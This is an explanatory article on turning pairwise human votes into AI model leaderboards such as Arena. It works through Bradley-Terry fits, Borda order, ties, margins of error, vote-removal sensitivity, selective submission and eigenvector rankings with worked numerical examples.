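# Ranking AI models from pairwise human votes when raters disagree

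## What pairwise votes record and what a ranking is used for

People ask AI models for many things that have no answer key, such as a cover letter, a bug fix or an explanation of a lease. To compare models on such work, researchers and companies often ask people, called *raters*, to read two models' answers to the same request and vote for the better one. A statistical procedure then turns many of these votes into a single ordered list, or leaderboard. Raters disagree, sometimes by accident and sometimes because they want different things from a model. Anyone who publishes a single ranking has to settle these disagreements somehow, and usually doesn't show readers that there were any.

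The best-known leaderboard of this kind is Arena. It opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project of the research group LMSYS, later became a company called LMArena, and took its present name in January 2026. On 22 November 2026, its main text chat leaderboard covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026).

### One vote, from prompt to score

An Arena user types a prompt, and two unnamed models answer it side by side. The user then picks one of four outcomes: the left answer is better, the right answer is better, the two tie, or both are bad. The site reveals which models wrote the answers only after the user votes. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast once users know the names do not count towards the official rankings. Because raters write their own prompts, two raters who judge the same pair of models have almost always judged them on different prompts.

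Users can continue the conversation after voting. Since a redesign in May 2025, the site has passed the winning answer as context to two newly drawn models, and the same user can vote again. LMArena (2025) found that about 70% of votes were the first in their session, though one session had 118 votes. Arena has since added a second source of votes by turning a tenth of ordinary one-model chats into battles between two random models. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, these votes have counted since 12 May 2026, but only when the user picks a winner. Arena found that they favour the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier turns. It corrects for both biases when it computes scores for the text leaderboard and several others.

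Since September 2025, Arena has excluded from its scores the votes of users whose voting patterns look statistically anomalous, because it believes such users vote arbitrarily. A model also needs at least 1,000 votes, and usually more, to appear on the leaderboard. New and leading models appear in more battles than others, so Arena reweights the votes to keep this uneven matching from biasing the result, according to its policy page, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*.

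The scores come from a Bradley-Terry model, in which each AI model has one score and its chance of beating another depends only on the difference between their scores. Because only differences matter, the scale needs a fixed reference point. In its 2025 analysis, LMArena set an older model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114 points. LMArena computes every leaderboard on its site with its public code package, *Arena-Rank*.

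The text board also adjusts for style, a step that LMSYS (2024) introduced, and Arena publishes an unadjusted version too. The adjustment covers an answer's length and its number of headings, bold passages and list items, so that a model gains less from looking thorough. The same adjustment applies to all raters. If half of them strongly like bullet points and the other half strongly dislike them, the two effects cancel, and the ranking fits neither half.

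### What the board shows

Each row gives a model's rank, its "rank spread", its score with a margin of error, the number of votes and the price of using it. Arena ranks models by score. It calculates a model's best possible rank by putting that model at the top of its margin and every rival at the bottom of theirs, and its worst possible rank by doing the reverse. In the November 2026 table, the model in 24th place has 1,485 points, plus or minus 10, from 3,995 votes, and its spread runs from 9th to 50th. Two Google models at the top of the table have 1,526 and 1,522 points, and each has a spread from 1st to 3rd.

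A narrow margin of error means that another batch of votes from the same crowd would give nearly the same score, not that the raters agree. A model that four in ten raters reliably reject can have as narrow a margin as one that every rater finds slightly better than its rivals, provided both have enough votes.

Visitors can filter the board by subject. On software and IT prompts, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads by one point, compared with seven on the main board (Arena, 2026). These category boards separate votes by type of prompt but not by type of rater. When Arena launched its "Expert" board in November 2025, it used the 5.5% of prompts it judged most demanding, based on their depth of reasoning and specificity. The "Legal & Government" board includes votes on legal prompts whether they come from a lawyer or a tenant with a dispute. Another version of the board excludes ties, which removes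 about a quarter of the leading models' votes, according to Arena's counts.

In July 2026, Arena added two other kinds of ranking, according to its *Product Changelog*. One takes factual accuracy into account. The other, AutoEvals, relies on reward models, which are programs trained to predict which answer people would prefer. AutoEvals learns from past Arena votes, so its training data includes any disagreement in those votes.

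### What the public data contain

Arena releases a fraction of its votes. The July 2025 release covers about 140,000 conversations from April to July of that year. Each row holds the names of the two models, the outcome, the full conversation, task category tags, a session number, and the time and language of the vote. The data do not include the identity of the rater, as Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*. The session number links votes within one continuous conversation, which generally come from one person, but it does not link that conversation to one the same person starts the next day. In an earlier and smaller release, LMSYS (2023) attached an anonymised user ID to each of 33,000 conversations from the spring of 2023.

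The missing ID matters because a person's lasting preferences carry over from one conversation to the next. Researchers also can't easily compare different raters on the same prompt, because prompts in the 2025 release almost never recur across pairs of models, according to *Arena 140K*, Stanford AIMS Lab's documentation page for the data.

Analysts must also decide how to score votes that don't pick a winner, a choice few leaderboard readers know about. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, counted 135,634 judgments in this release. The left model won 35.8%, the right model won 36.7%, and the remaining 27.5% were ties, including "both bad" votes. Moondra and colleagues discard "both bad" votes and count a tie as half a win for each model, while the Stanford AIMS Lab scores "both bad" as a loss for both.

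For each pair of models, the *pooled table* shows the share of all votes that each one won. It keeps only the models and outcomes, so it does not record who voted. For three invented models with 100 votes on each pair, it might look like this.

| Share of votes that the row's model won | against X | against Y | against Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 60% | 70% |
| Y | 40% | – | 60% |
| Z | 30% | 40% | – |

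A plain Bradley-Terry ranking needs only this table and the number of votes behind each cell. These data don't include why 40 people preferred Y to X, so the ranking can't take their reasons into account.

### Why votes split

Suppose 100 raters each voted once between X and Y, and X won 60 votes. At least three quite different situations could produce that result.

One is random variation in each person's vote. Perhaps all 100 raters are nearly indifferent and lean slightly towards X, so any of them might vote the other way tomorrow. The 2025 release has a likely example. Jung and colleagues found more than 1,000 prompts that consisted only of a greeting such as "hi there", and raters declared a winner in 79% of these cases although the answers often barely differed. Jung and colleagues take this as a sign of arbitrary choices, which is probably right for most of the votes, since raters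 could have declared a tie. But some people may really prefer a warmer greeting, and checking this would require having the same person choose again.

The prompts may also have differed. Everyone might agree that X writes better code and Y writes better verse, and the votes would still split if 60 of the 100 raters asked for code. Jung and colleagues count about 30% of the prompts in the 2025 release as software prompts, so code accounts for about that much of a model's overall score. The stage of a conversation also matters. LMArena found that Gemini models won less often from the second vote of a session onwards, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet won more often.

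The split may also come from lasting differences between people. For example, sixty raters might prefer X's short answers whatever they ask, while forty prefer Y's long ones, and all of them would vote the same way next month. Lasting differences in which models people prefer are called *heterogeneous preferences*. Collecting more votes averages out the random choices of the indifferent raters, but it doesn't remove the disagreement between these two groups.

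Real votes mix all of this, and the available labels do not separate it cleanly. Moondra and colleagues report that votes agree much more within a language than across languages. This may be because Hungarian speakers want something different from a model than English speakers do. It may also be because some models write poor Hungarian, in which case English speakers who could read it would vote the same way. The language tag alone does not show whether the disagreement comes from the voters or the prompts.

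### Four uses of a ranking

How much a 60–40 split matters depends on what someone wants to do with the list.

**Choosing one default model.** A company that buys one model for all its staff will pick X. If the raters were close to indifferent, the choice matters little and the company can decide on price. Arena's overview page already recommends a "Daily Driver", MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which performs nearly as well as the leaders at a tenth of the price. If the split came from the prompts, the company should find out what its own staff mostly ask for. If the raters form two lasting camps, the problem is more serious, because 40% of the staff will work every day with the model they like less. A more precise estimate of the 60% won't help them. It would help to know how much they mind, but pairwise votes don't record that.

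**Drawing up a shortlist to try.** Someone who plans to test five models themselves loses little if the top two are in the wrong order. They lose more if all five please the same people. In November 2026, the top ten models on Arena's text leaderboard were six from Anthropic, three from Google and one from Meta. Models from one company may suit different tastes, but a rater who disagrees with the majority has no particular reason to expect a good match in such a list. Moondra and colleagues chose six models to complement one another and found that this set served twice as many votes as the top six of a global ranking. The researchers counted votes because the data did not let them count people.

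**Sending each request to a suitable model.** A router is a program that chooses a model for each prompt. Arena released one called Max in February 2026, built on more than five million votes. Differences between prompts complicate a single ranking, but they make a router useful. It can send code to X and verse to Y, and everyone benefits. Lasting differences between people help only if the router has information about the user. A router that uses only the prompt will send the camp of sixty and the camp of forty to the same model. Random variation mainly means that the router's designers need more votes to learn which model suits which kind of request.

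**Measuring progress.** In Arena's published leaderboard history, the average score of the top five text models rose from a little over 1,000 in May 2023 to nearly 1,500. Disagreement among raters does little to distort this comparison if it stays the same from year to year, but a change in the mix of raters can distort it. If the share of raters who prefer Y to X grows from 40% to 60%, Y overtakes X although neither model has changed. The mix of prompts changes too. When LMArena started counting all the votes in a session instead of only the first, every Gemini model's score fell and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rose. The votes from ordinary chats that Arena began counting in May 2026 lean towards longer queries, harder prompts and code. Shifts like these can hardly explain a rise of nearly 500 points, but they could explain a five-point gain by one model.

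### How much each vote counts

Whoever computes a ranking also decides how much each vote counts. With *equal weights*, every vote counts the same, regardless of the rater or prompt. With *fixed weights*, some votes count more under a rule set before looking at the results, for instance so that Spanish speakers' share of the total weight matches their share of a company's customers. With *endogenous weights*, the weights on raters, votes or opponents are computed from the votes together with the ranking, so a rater's influence can depend on how that rater voted.

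Arena's correction for uneven matching is a fixed weight, since it depends on how often two models met, not on which one won. Its filter for anomalous users is closer to an endogenous weight, because it sets a person's weight to zero based on how that person voted. The filter is meant to exclude people who vote arbitrarily, but depending on how the test works, it might also exclude people with consistent but very unusual taste.

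## Fitting a Bradley-Terry ranking and reading its scores

The Bradley-Terry model turns the pooled table into one score for each AI model. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929, and Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) recount in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. If s(A) is model A's score and s(B) is model B's, the model assumes that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(s(B) − s(A)))

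Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. If A leads by one unit, it wins 73% of the time, and if it leads by two, it wins 88%. The lead s(A) − s(B) is the *log-odds* of a win for A, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's chance of winning to B's. An equivalent form replaces each score s with a strength, exp(s), so that a model of strength 3 beats a model of strength 1 three times out of four.

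Leaderboards usually show these scores on the Elo scale from chess. A lead of 400 Elo points means odds of ten to one, so one unit of log-odds is 400 / ln 10, or about 174 points. A 10-point lead means winning 51.4% of votes, and a 100-point lead means winning 64%.

Chatbot Arena switched from Elo ratings to a Bradley-Terry fit in December 2023, according to the University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025), although people often still call its scores Elo ratings. An Elo rating moves a little after every game. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024) explain in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* that such a running score never settles, although it can follow a change in the votes. A Bradley-Terry fit does settle, because it uses all the votes at once.

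### Four groups of raters

Suppose that raters compare three models, and that each rater always votes according to one of four fixed orders.

| Share of raters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | A | B | C |
| 26% | B | A | C |
| 10% | B | C | A |
| 10% | C | B | A |

Each entry in the pooled table is the combined share of the groups that prefer one model to another. Only the largest group prefers A to B, so A wins 54% of those votes. That group and the 26% group prefer A to C, so A wins 80% against C. Everyone except the raters who put C first prefers B to C, so B wins 90% against C.

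| Share of votes that the row's model won | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 54% | 80% |
| B | 46% | – | 90% |
| C | 20% | 10% | – |

A is the first choice of most raters. It also beats each rival head to head, which makes it a *Condorcet winner* in voting theory.

### Finding the scores

To fit the model, one looks for the scores that make the recorded votes as probable as possible. With 100 votes on each pair, this means maximising the log-likelihood:

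54 log P(A beats B) + 46 log P(B beats A) + 80 log P(A beats C) + 20 log P(C beats A) + 90 log P(B beats C) + 10 log P(C beats B)

Its derivatives are zero when, for every model, the number of wins predicted from the scores equals the number of wins in the data. Here A has 54 + 80 = 134 wins, B has 46 + 90 = 136, and C has 30.

The scores can be calculated in a spreadsheet by repeating a short calculation. Every model starts with a strength of 1. In each round, a model's new strength is its number of wins divided by a sum over its opponents. Each opponent's term in the sum is the number of votes between the two models divided by their combined current strengths. In the first round, A's new strength is 134 / (100/2 + 100/2) = 1.34. The rounds continue until the ratios between the strengths stop changing.

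| Round | Strength of A | Strength of B | Strength of C | B divided by A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.340 | 1.360 | 0.300 | 1.015 |
| 2 | 1.367 | 1.398 | 0.247 | 1.023 |
| 3 | 1.366 | 1.403 | 0.244 | 1.027 |

The ratio of B's strength to A's settles at 1.032 within about ten rounds. B therefore ranks first, leading by 0.032 log-odds, or 5.5 Elo points, although 54% of the raters rank A first.

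A model that has won every vote has no finite score, because a higher score always fits the votes better. A small penalty on large scores solves this. For real data, LMArena's package handles the iteration, and a short script that uses it can fit the July 2025 release and print the top ten.

### Why B comes first

The fitted scores do not reproduce any of the three results exactly.

| Result | Recorded | Predicted by the fit |
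|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 54% | 49.2% |
| A beats C | 80% | 84.8% |
| B beats C | 90% | 85.2% |

No other scores would reproduce these shares either. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that A beats C equal the odds that A beats B multiplied by the odds that B beats C. A beats B at odds of 54 to 46 and B beats C at 9 to 1, so A should beat C at about 10.6 to 1, or 91% of the time, but it wins only 80%. More votes would not remove the mismatch, because these are the true shares in the population.

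Changing the formula for the win probability would not help much. Fang and colleagues show that a wide family of statistical models that give each competitor a single score satisfy *strong stochastic transitivity*. If A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, A must beat C at a rate no lower than the higher of those two rates. In this population, A would have to beat C at least 90% of the time. A large leaderboard also has far more pairwise results to fit than scores. Arena's 427 text models form 90,951 pairs, while a Bradley-Terry fit has only 426 free scores.

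When no scores fit the votes exactly, the balance condition determines the fitted scores. Suppose that every pair has the same number of votes and that B has a higher score than A. The scores then predict that B wins more than half its votes against A and does better than A against every other opponent. B's predicted total is therefore higher than A's, and since predicted totals equal recorded totals, B must have won more votes. The same argument works for any two models, so when every pair has the same number of votes, the fitted order is always the *Borda order*, the order of models by average share of votes won against all the others. This holds even when the Bradley-Terry model is wrong.

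A's average share is 67% and B's is 68%. A leads B by 8 percentage points when raters compare the two directly, but B's share against C is 10 points higher than A's. 20% of raters put A last, and none put B last. Someone choosing a default for a whole company might prefer B for this reason. But a reader would be wrong to take B's first place to mean that most people prefer it to A.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves this result for a wider class of problems. It defines *hidden context* as anything that affects people's judgments but that the fitted model does not receive as input, such as the rater's identity, mood or instructions. The paper studies reward models, which score individual answers but are fit with the same likelihood. If the pairs are a uniform random sample and the data are unlimited, the fit ranks the alternatives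 by their Borda count, averaged over the hidden context.

One example is a college admissions chatbot whose customers come mostly from high-income families. Most customers prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This slightly benefits the majority but greatly harms the students who need the grant. The votes record only which answer each person preferred, so the calculation doesn't account for the size of that harm.

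Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that people can gain by misreporting their preferences. In the A, B, C population, suppose some of the raters whose favorite is A always vote for C over B. If 3% of all raters do this, B's average falls to 66.5% and A takes first place. On a site that hides the models' names, a rater would first have to guess which model wrote which answer.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) connects this to voting theory, where researchers have long known that the Borda rule can fail to select a Condorcet winner. It also cites Dai and Fleisig's caution that elections have a fixed set of candidates, while a chatbot can produce endless different answers. That difference matters less for a leaderboard, which ranks a fixed list of models.

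### How the choice of pairs affects the order

The fitted order is guaranteed to match the Borda order only when every pair has the same number of votes. If a site shows A against B twice as often as each of the other two pairs, the fit puts A first by 0.053 log-odds, or 9 points, even though the raters and their opinions are the same. The order changes once the A–B pair has 25% more votes than each of the others. The mix of pairs would affect only the precision of the scores if the Bradley-Terry model were correct, but it can change which AI model ranks first when Bradley-Terry is wrong.

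Real sites have good reason to sample pairs unevenly. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) developed a rule that favours the pairs for which one more vote would most reduce the margins of error. In a simulation based on real votes, estimating the win table to a given precision took 4,400 votes with the rule and 6,800 with random pairing. The saving was smaller for the scores, which took 16,400 votes with the rule and 17,200 with random pairing.

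To correct for uneven sampling, Chiang and colleagues weight each vote by 1/P, where P is the probability that the site sampled that pair. In the example, P is one half for A–B and one quarter for each of the other pairs, so the votes get weights of 2, 4 and 4. With 200, 100 and 100 votes, every pair has a total weight of 400, and B returns to first place, 5.5 points ahead. Arena introduced an improved version of this weighting in July 2025. This widened the margins of error, because a few heavily weighted votes now have a large effect on the scores, and more models were tied.

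Weighting matters less when the data are already balanced. A University of Michigan study reported that Bradley-Terry rankings were accurate only when each model had an equal number of comparisons. Glicko, a rating system used in e-sports, gave the study's most consistent results on uneven data.

Weighting every pair equally is reasonable, but it makes the order depend on which other models are on the list. If the site removes C, A leads B by 28 points. If instead a company adds a copy of A that raters cannot tell from the original, A and its copy each average 61.3% and B averages 60.7%. B drops from first place to third, although no rater has changed their mind about the three original models.

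Arena adjusts for style and position by adding terms to the score difference in the fit. Each feature has one coefficient, shared by all raters. Models with separate parameters for each rater come up later, with the methods for weighting raters.

### Ties

The basic Bradley-Terry model allows only wins and losses. Analysts can count a tie as half a win for each side, as Chiang and colleagues do in their fit, or drop it, and the choice can change the gaps between scores considerably. If an AI model wins 45 votes, loses 30 and ties 25, counting ties as half-wins gives it a 57.5% win rate and a 53-point lead, while dropping them gives it 60% and a 70-point lead.

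Statisticians have also built ties into the model. In Rao and Kupper's 1967 version, a rater names a winner only if the difference between the answers exceeds a threshold, which is estimated along with the scores. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) tests this version and a similar one by Davidson on Arena votes. With one threshold for all pairs, the predictions for ties were off by more than 10%. Letting the threshold depend on which two AI models were being compared cut the error by a factor of about 100. This suggests that some pairs tie much more often than their scores alone imply.

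### What the margin of error covers

Arena gives each score a 95% confidence interval. Until July 2025, it computed these intervals with the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the recorded votes, refits the scores to each sample and measures how much they vary. It then switched to a formula that gives nearly the same intervals with far less computing.

Chiang and colleagues prefer to compute confidence intervals with the *sandwich* estimator. The standard formula estimates random variation from the fitted model, so it can be wrong when the model is wrong. The sandwich formula estimates it from the differences between the actual votes and the model's predictions. Its intervals are therefore valid even for a population like the one above, but they cover the scores the fit would reach with unlimited votes, which in this population put B ahead of A.

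With 1,000 votes per pair, the margin of error on the 5.5-point gap between A and B would be about 19 points. The margin would shrink to the size of the gap at about 12,000 votes per pair. With more votes than that, the site could report with 95% confidence that B ranks above A, even though most raters put A first.

These calculations assume that votes are independent. If a few people with lasting preferences cast many of the votes, the interval understates the uncertainty. Without rater IDs, an analyst cannot correct for this properly.

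### Choosing the target before the method

In *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026) propose deciding what a score should mean before estimating it. Their method does not assume that the Bradley-Terry model is true. The analyst first picks a formula that turns the win probabilities for all pairs into scores. Scoring each model by its average win probability gives the Borda order by definition. Another option uses scores from a random walk over the models, which is related to the eigenvector rankings in the next section.

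A third option, which they call a Bradley-Terry projection, takes the log-odds for each pair and finds the scores whose differences come closest to them in the least-squares sense. These scores match the usual ones when the Bradley-Terry model holds but can differ a lot when it fails. On the pooled table above, the projection puts B 28 points ahead of A, about five times the lead from the likelihood fit, because log-odds rise more steeply as a share nears 100%, so B's 90% against C counts for more. Either method could reasonably be called "Bradley-Terry" on a leaderboard.

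The analyst then estimates the win probabilities, which may depend on the prompt. Any machine learning method can do this, and it can use an AI judge that predicts how people would vote. Putting these predictions directly into the formula would carry their errors into the scores. Frauen and colleagues add a correction, computed from the actual human votes, that removes most of this bias and gives valid confidence intervals. The method requires that every pair has some chance of being selected for a vote, and that the selection depends only on the prompt.

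This makes a leaderboard's choices easier to inspect because the publisher has to write down the formula, but the publisher still has to choose which one to use. For example, a formula that counts how many rivals a model beats by majority would put A first, but its scores would jump whenever a model's share of the votes against a rival crossed 50%, which makes it hard to attach a margin of error. All of these formulas also start from win probabilities that already combine the raters, so none of them shows which groups disagree.

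### Top ranks that depend on a few votes

A ranking can be unreliable even if raters have no lasting differences. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the top model. Because checking every subset would take too long, they estimated how much each vote affects the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and refitted the scores exactly. The refit confirms every change they report, but the search may miss smaller sets of votes that would also change the top model.

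Removing just two of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes (0.003%) moved one version of GPT-4 from second place to first, ahead of another version of GPT-4. In both votes, it had lost to much weaker models, which ranked 43rd and 45th. Such an unexpected loss lowers a model's score more than a loss to a close rival.

| Data | Votes or games removed to change first place | Share of all |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
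| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

MT-bench uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert raters, which Huang and colleagues think may explain why its top place is harder to change. It also compares only six models, so the top two may be further apart. The basketball result shows the problem also occurs outside AI and in rankings that don't depend on taste.

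Such figures describe the worst case, because someone has to pick exactly the right votes. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, found that random changes to the votes barely affect the ranking. Their search on the same Arena data had to remove five votes or reverse three to change the ranking. Making the lower model overtake by more than the margins of error took 13 times as many changes on average. Readers who already treat models with overlapping margins of error as tied therefore have less reason to worry that two votes could change the ranking.

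In the A, B, C population, with 10,000 votes on each pair, about 200 of the 30,000 votes, or 0.7%, would have to be removed to put A back in first place. By the standard of the table above, B's lead is fairly secure. Removing votes tests whether a close result could easily have gone the other way, but it cannot detect that a stable result goes against most raters' first choice.

### Selective submission

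A company can also influence its ranking through the models it submits. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied two million battles and found that Chatbot Arena let some companies test several versions of a model in private and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

Choosing the highest of many versions' scores inflates the result even if the versions are equally good. If 27 identical versions each have a margin of error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 10 points too high on average, purely by chance. The interval on the published score does not account for this, because it is calculated as if only one version had been tested. If the versions differ in quality, part of the gain is real, but only if the company releases the top-scoring version.

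Singh and colleagues also found unequal access to votes. Google and OpenAI received an estimated 19.2% and 20.4% of the data, while 83 models with openly available weights received 29.7% combined. This matters because companies can train on the data. In one experiment, raising the share of Arena data in training from zero to 70% increased a model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a test built from Arena prompts. Such training teaches a model what Arena's raters like, which may not be what other users want.

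Several of these researchers work at Cohere, which had submitted models to the site, and they disclose that this experience prompted the study. A statement from Arena supports part of their account. In April 2025, Arena wrote that Meta should have made clear that its high-scoring Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Since September 2025, Arena has marked the score of any model tested anonymously as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive after the model's public release. The new votes remove the advantage of a lucky test score, because the luck does not carry over to them, but they do not remove an advantage gained by training on what Arena's raters like.

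## Ranking by eigenvector and where it departs from Bradley-Terry

When every pair of models has the same number of votes, Bradley-Terry orders the models by total wins, so a win over the weakest model counts as much as a win over the leader. In an eigenvector ranking, the value of a win depends on the opponent's score. Each score then depends on all the others, so the method solves for them together by finding an eigenvector of a matrix built from the votes. An eigenvector is a list of numbers that keeps its proportions when the matrix multiplies it. Matrices used for ranking normally have only one eigenvector, apart from scale, whose entries are all positive, and those entries are the scores.

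Two quite different methods are called eigenvector ranking. In the A, B, C population, the Bradley-Terry fit puts B 5.5 Elo points ahead of A. One eigenvector method puts A first, and the other puts B first by a much wider gap than Bradley-Terry does.

### Rank Centrality: a walk towards the winners

*Rank Centrality* (Negahban, Oh and Shah, 2012) ranks items using a random walk, here between models. At each step, the walker picks one of the other models at random and moves there with a probability equal to the share of votes that model won against the current one. Otherwise, the walker stays put. A model's score is the share of time the walker spends at it in the long run.

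From A, the walker picks B half the time. B won 46% of the votes between A and B, so the chance of moving from A to B is 23%. The other chances are calculated the same way.

| Walker is at | Next at A | Next at B | Next at C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 67% | 23% | 10% |
| B | 27% | 68% | 5% |
| C | 40% | 45% | 15% |

Starting with a one-third chance of being at each model and applying the table repeatedly gives the long-run shares. After one step, the chance of being at A is (0.67 + 0.27 + 0.40) / 3 = 0.447.

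| Step | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.447 | 0.453 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.462 | 0.456 | 0.082 |
| 3 | 0.465 | 0.453 | 0.081 |
| Long run | 0.468 | 0.451 | 0.082 |

The first step gives the Borda order, with B ahead, because it weights all opponents equally. From the second step on, A leads. In the long run, the walker arrives at each model as often as it leaves. It leaves A at a rate of 0.4677 × 0.33 = 0.1543 and arrives there from B and C at a rate of 0.4508 × 0.27 + 0.0815 × 0.40 = 0.1543.

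These scores correspond to Bradley-Terry strengths, so their logarithms go on the usual scale. A leads B by 0.037 log-odds, or 6.4 Elo points.

### Why A overtakes B

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) describes an older way to reach the same scores, which the statistician Henry Daniels proposed in 1969. After each contest, the loser pays the winner a stake that depends only on the loser. The scores are the stakes at which every competitor breaks even. Beating B earns 0.45 and beating C earns 0.08, so B earns little from its excellent record against C.

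The break-even condition also shows exactly where the method departs from Bradley-Terry. Let a be the share of votes that model i wins against j, and let p(i) and p(j) be their scores. What i collects from j, minus what it pays, is

a × p(j) − (1 − a) × p(i) = (p(i) + p(j)) × (a − p(i) / (p(i) + p(j)))

The last bracket is the recorded share minus the share Bradley-Terry would predict. A Bradley-Terry fit makes these differences add up to zero for each model. Rank Centrality multiplies each difference by the two models' combined score, then makes the results add up to zero. It is therefore a Bradley-Terry fit that gives more weight to pairs of strong models. Here the weights are 0.92 for A–B, 0.55 for A–C and 0.53 for B–C, as if A and B had met about 1.7 times as often as the other pairs. An ordinary fit already ranks A first once the A–B pair has over 25% more votes than each of the others.

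This weighting may suit someone who mainly wants to choose between the leading models, but it does not guarantee that a Condorcet winner such as A comes first. If a company adds a copy of C that raters cannot tell from the original, the walker spends more time at weak models, from which it moves to B more often than to A, and B then leads by 10 points. The order still depends on which other models are on the list, as it does with Bradley-Terry.

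### PageRank and the cost of losing

PageRank, which Google developed in the 1990s to rank web pages, also scores items by a random walk. Its walker follows a randomly chosen link from the current page. For votes, a link runs from the loser to the winner, so a walker at model A moves to B or C in proportion to A's losses to each. Unlike the Rank Centrality walker, which can stay at a strong model, this walker must leave A even if A rarely loses.

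On the same population, PageRank gives scores of 0.42, 0.39 and 0.19. The order does not change, but C's score more than doubles, from 0.08 to 0.19. *PageRank and the Bradley-Terry model* (Selby, 2024) proves that dividing each model's PageRank score by its number of losses recovers the Bradley-Terry strengths when the results fit Bradley-Terry exactly. When every pair has the same number of votes, this division turns PageRank into Rank Centrality. Here, dividing the PageRank scores by losses of 0.66, 0.64 and 1.70, then rescaling, gives the Rank Centrality scores of 0.47, 0.45 and 0.08.

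The division matters most when some models appear far more often than others. In an example from Hamilton and colleagues, F beats G two times in three, G beats H two times in three, and F beats H four times in five. PageRank orders them correctly if all pairs meet equally often. If H meets each of the others six times as often as they meet each other, PageRank puts H first, because it counts H's extra wins without penalizing its more numerous losses. New and leading models get extra battles on Arena, so plain PageRank would be a poor choice there.

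Google's version also lets the walker jump to a random page, conventionally 15% of the time. This *damping* helps when parts of the network are not connected, but Selby shows that it breaks the exact link with Bradley-Terry. A ranking's name does not reliably show which version it uses. For example, Frauen and colleagues list a formula as Rank Centrality that gives the walker no chance of staying put, so it produces undamped PageRank scores.

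Even with the division, one surprising win can raise a team's rank a lot. Hamilton and colleagues describe a five-team tournament in which each pair meets once. Team E loses to B, C and D but beats A, one of the two best teams. E is joint last by number of wins and by Bradley-Terry. PageRank puts it joint first with A, and the scaled version puts it third, above a team with twice as many wins.

### Saaty's method: a matrix of ratios

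Thomas Saaty designed his eigenvector method for decisions in which a person states how many times better one option is than another. For votes, the odds of winning can replace these ratios. The first step is to write the odds for every pair in a matrix, with 1 on the diagonal. A beats B by 54 to 46, so A's entry against B is 54/46 = 1.174 and B's entry against A is 46/54 = 0.852.

| Odds that the row's model wins | against A | against B | against C |
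|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.174 | 4 |
| B | 0.852 | 1 | 9 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.111 | 1 |

The scores are the leading eigenvector of this matrix. A computer generally finds it by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix and rescaling the result. For three models, the eigenvector can instead be calculated directly by taking the geometric mean of each row, as *Theoretical properties of the eigenvector method* (Bozóki and Csató, 2026) describes.

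- A: the cube root of 1 × 1.174 × 4 is 1.675.
- B: the cube root of 0.852 × 1 × 9 is 1.972.
- C: the cube root of 0.25 × 0.111 × 1 is 0.303.

Dividing the three scores by their sum, 3.949, gives 0.42, 0.50 and 0.08. As a check, the first row times the undivided scores is 1.675 + 1.174 × 1.972 + 4 × 0.303 = 5.20, which is 3.106 times A's score. The other two rows give the same factor.

B now leads by 28 points, the same gap as in the Bradley-Terry projection that Frauen and colleagues define. The gaps match because taking geometric means of odds is the same as averaging log-odds. Saaty's method gives a lot of weight to results against weak models, while Rank Centrality gives them little. Saaty's method also fails if one model wins every vote against another, because the odds are then infinite.

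With more models, the shortcut no longer holds, and a better result against one opponent can lower a model's score. *On the monotonicity of the eigenvector method* (Csató and Petróczy, 2020) gives an example with six items in which the first is ahead of the fifth. Raising the first item's ratio against the second from 0.3 to 0.5 drops the first item behind the fifth and lowers its share of the total score.

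How often this happens depends on how badly the ratios contradict each other. Csató and Petróczy checked all 24,137,569 four-item matrices on Saaty's standard scale and found no case. In random matrices with five to nine items, they found no cases at low or moderate inconsistency, but it happened in about 2% of the heavily inconsistent ones. The rate on a real leaderboard could be quite different, because vote tables are not random matrices.

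Bozóki and Csató collect further problems:

- **Direction of the question.** Asking how much worse each item is, instead of how much better, can change the order. In one five-item example it reverses the order completely.
- **Size of the ratios.** In a chess example, a player with one win, against a joint leader, overtakes three players with two wins each once a win counts for more than about 3.5.
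- **Combining people.** Two people's matrices can each put the same item first while the eigenvector of the combined matrix puts another first.

The row geometric mean has none of these faults, however many items are compared, and can be computed in a spreadsheet. For a leaderboard, there is little reason to prefer Saaty's eigenvector.

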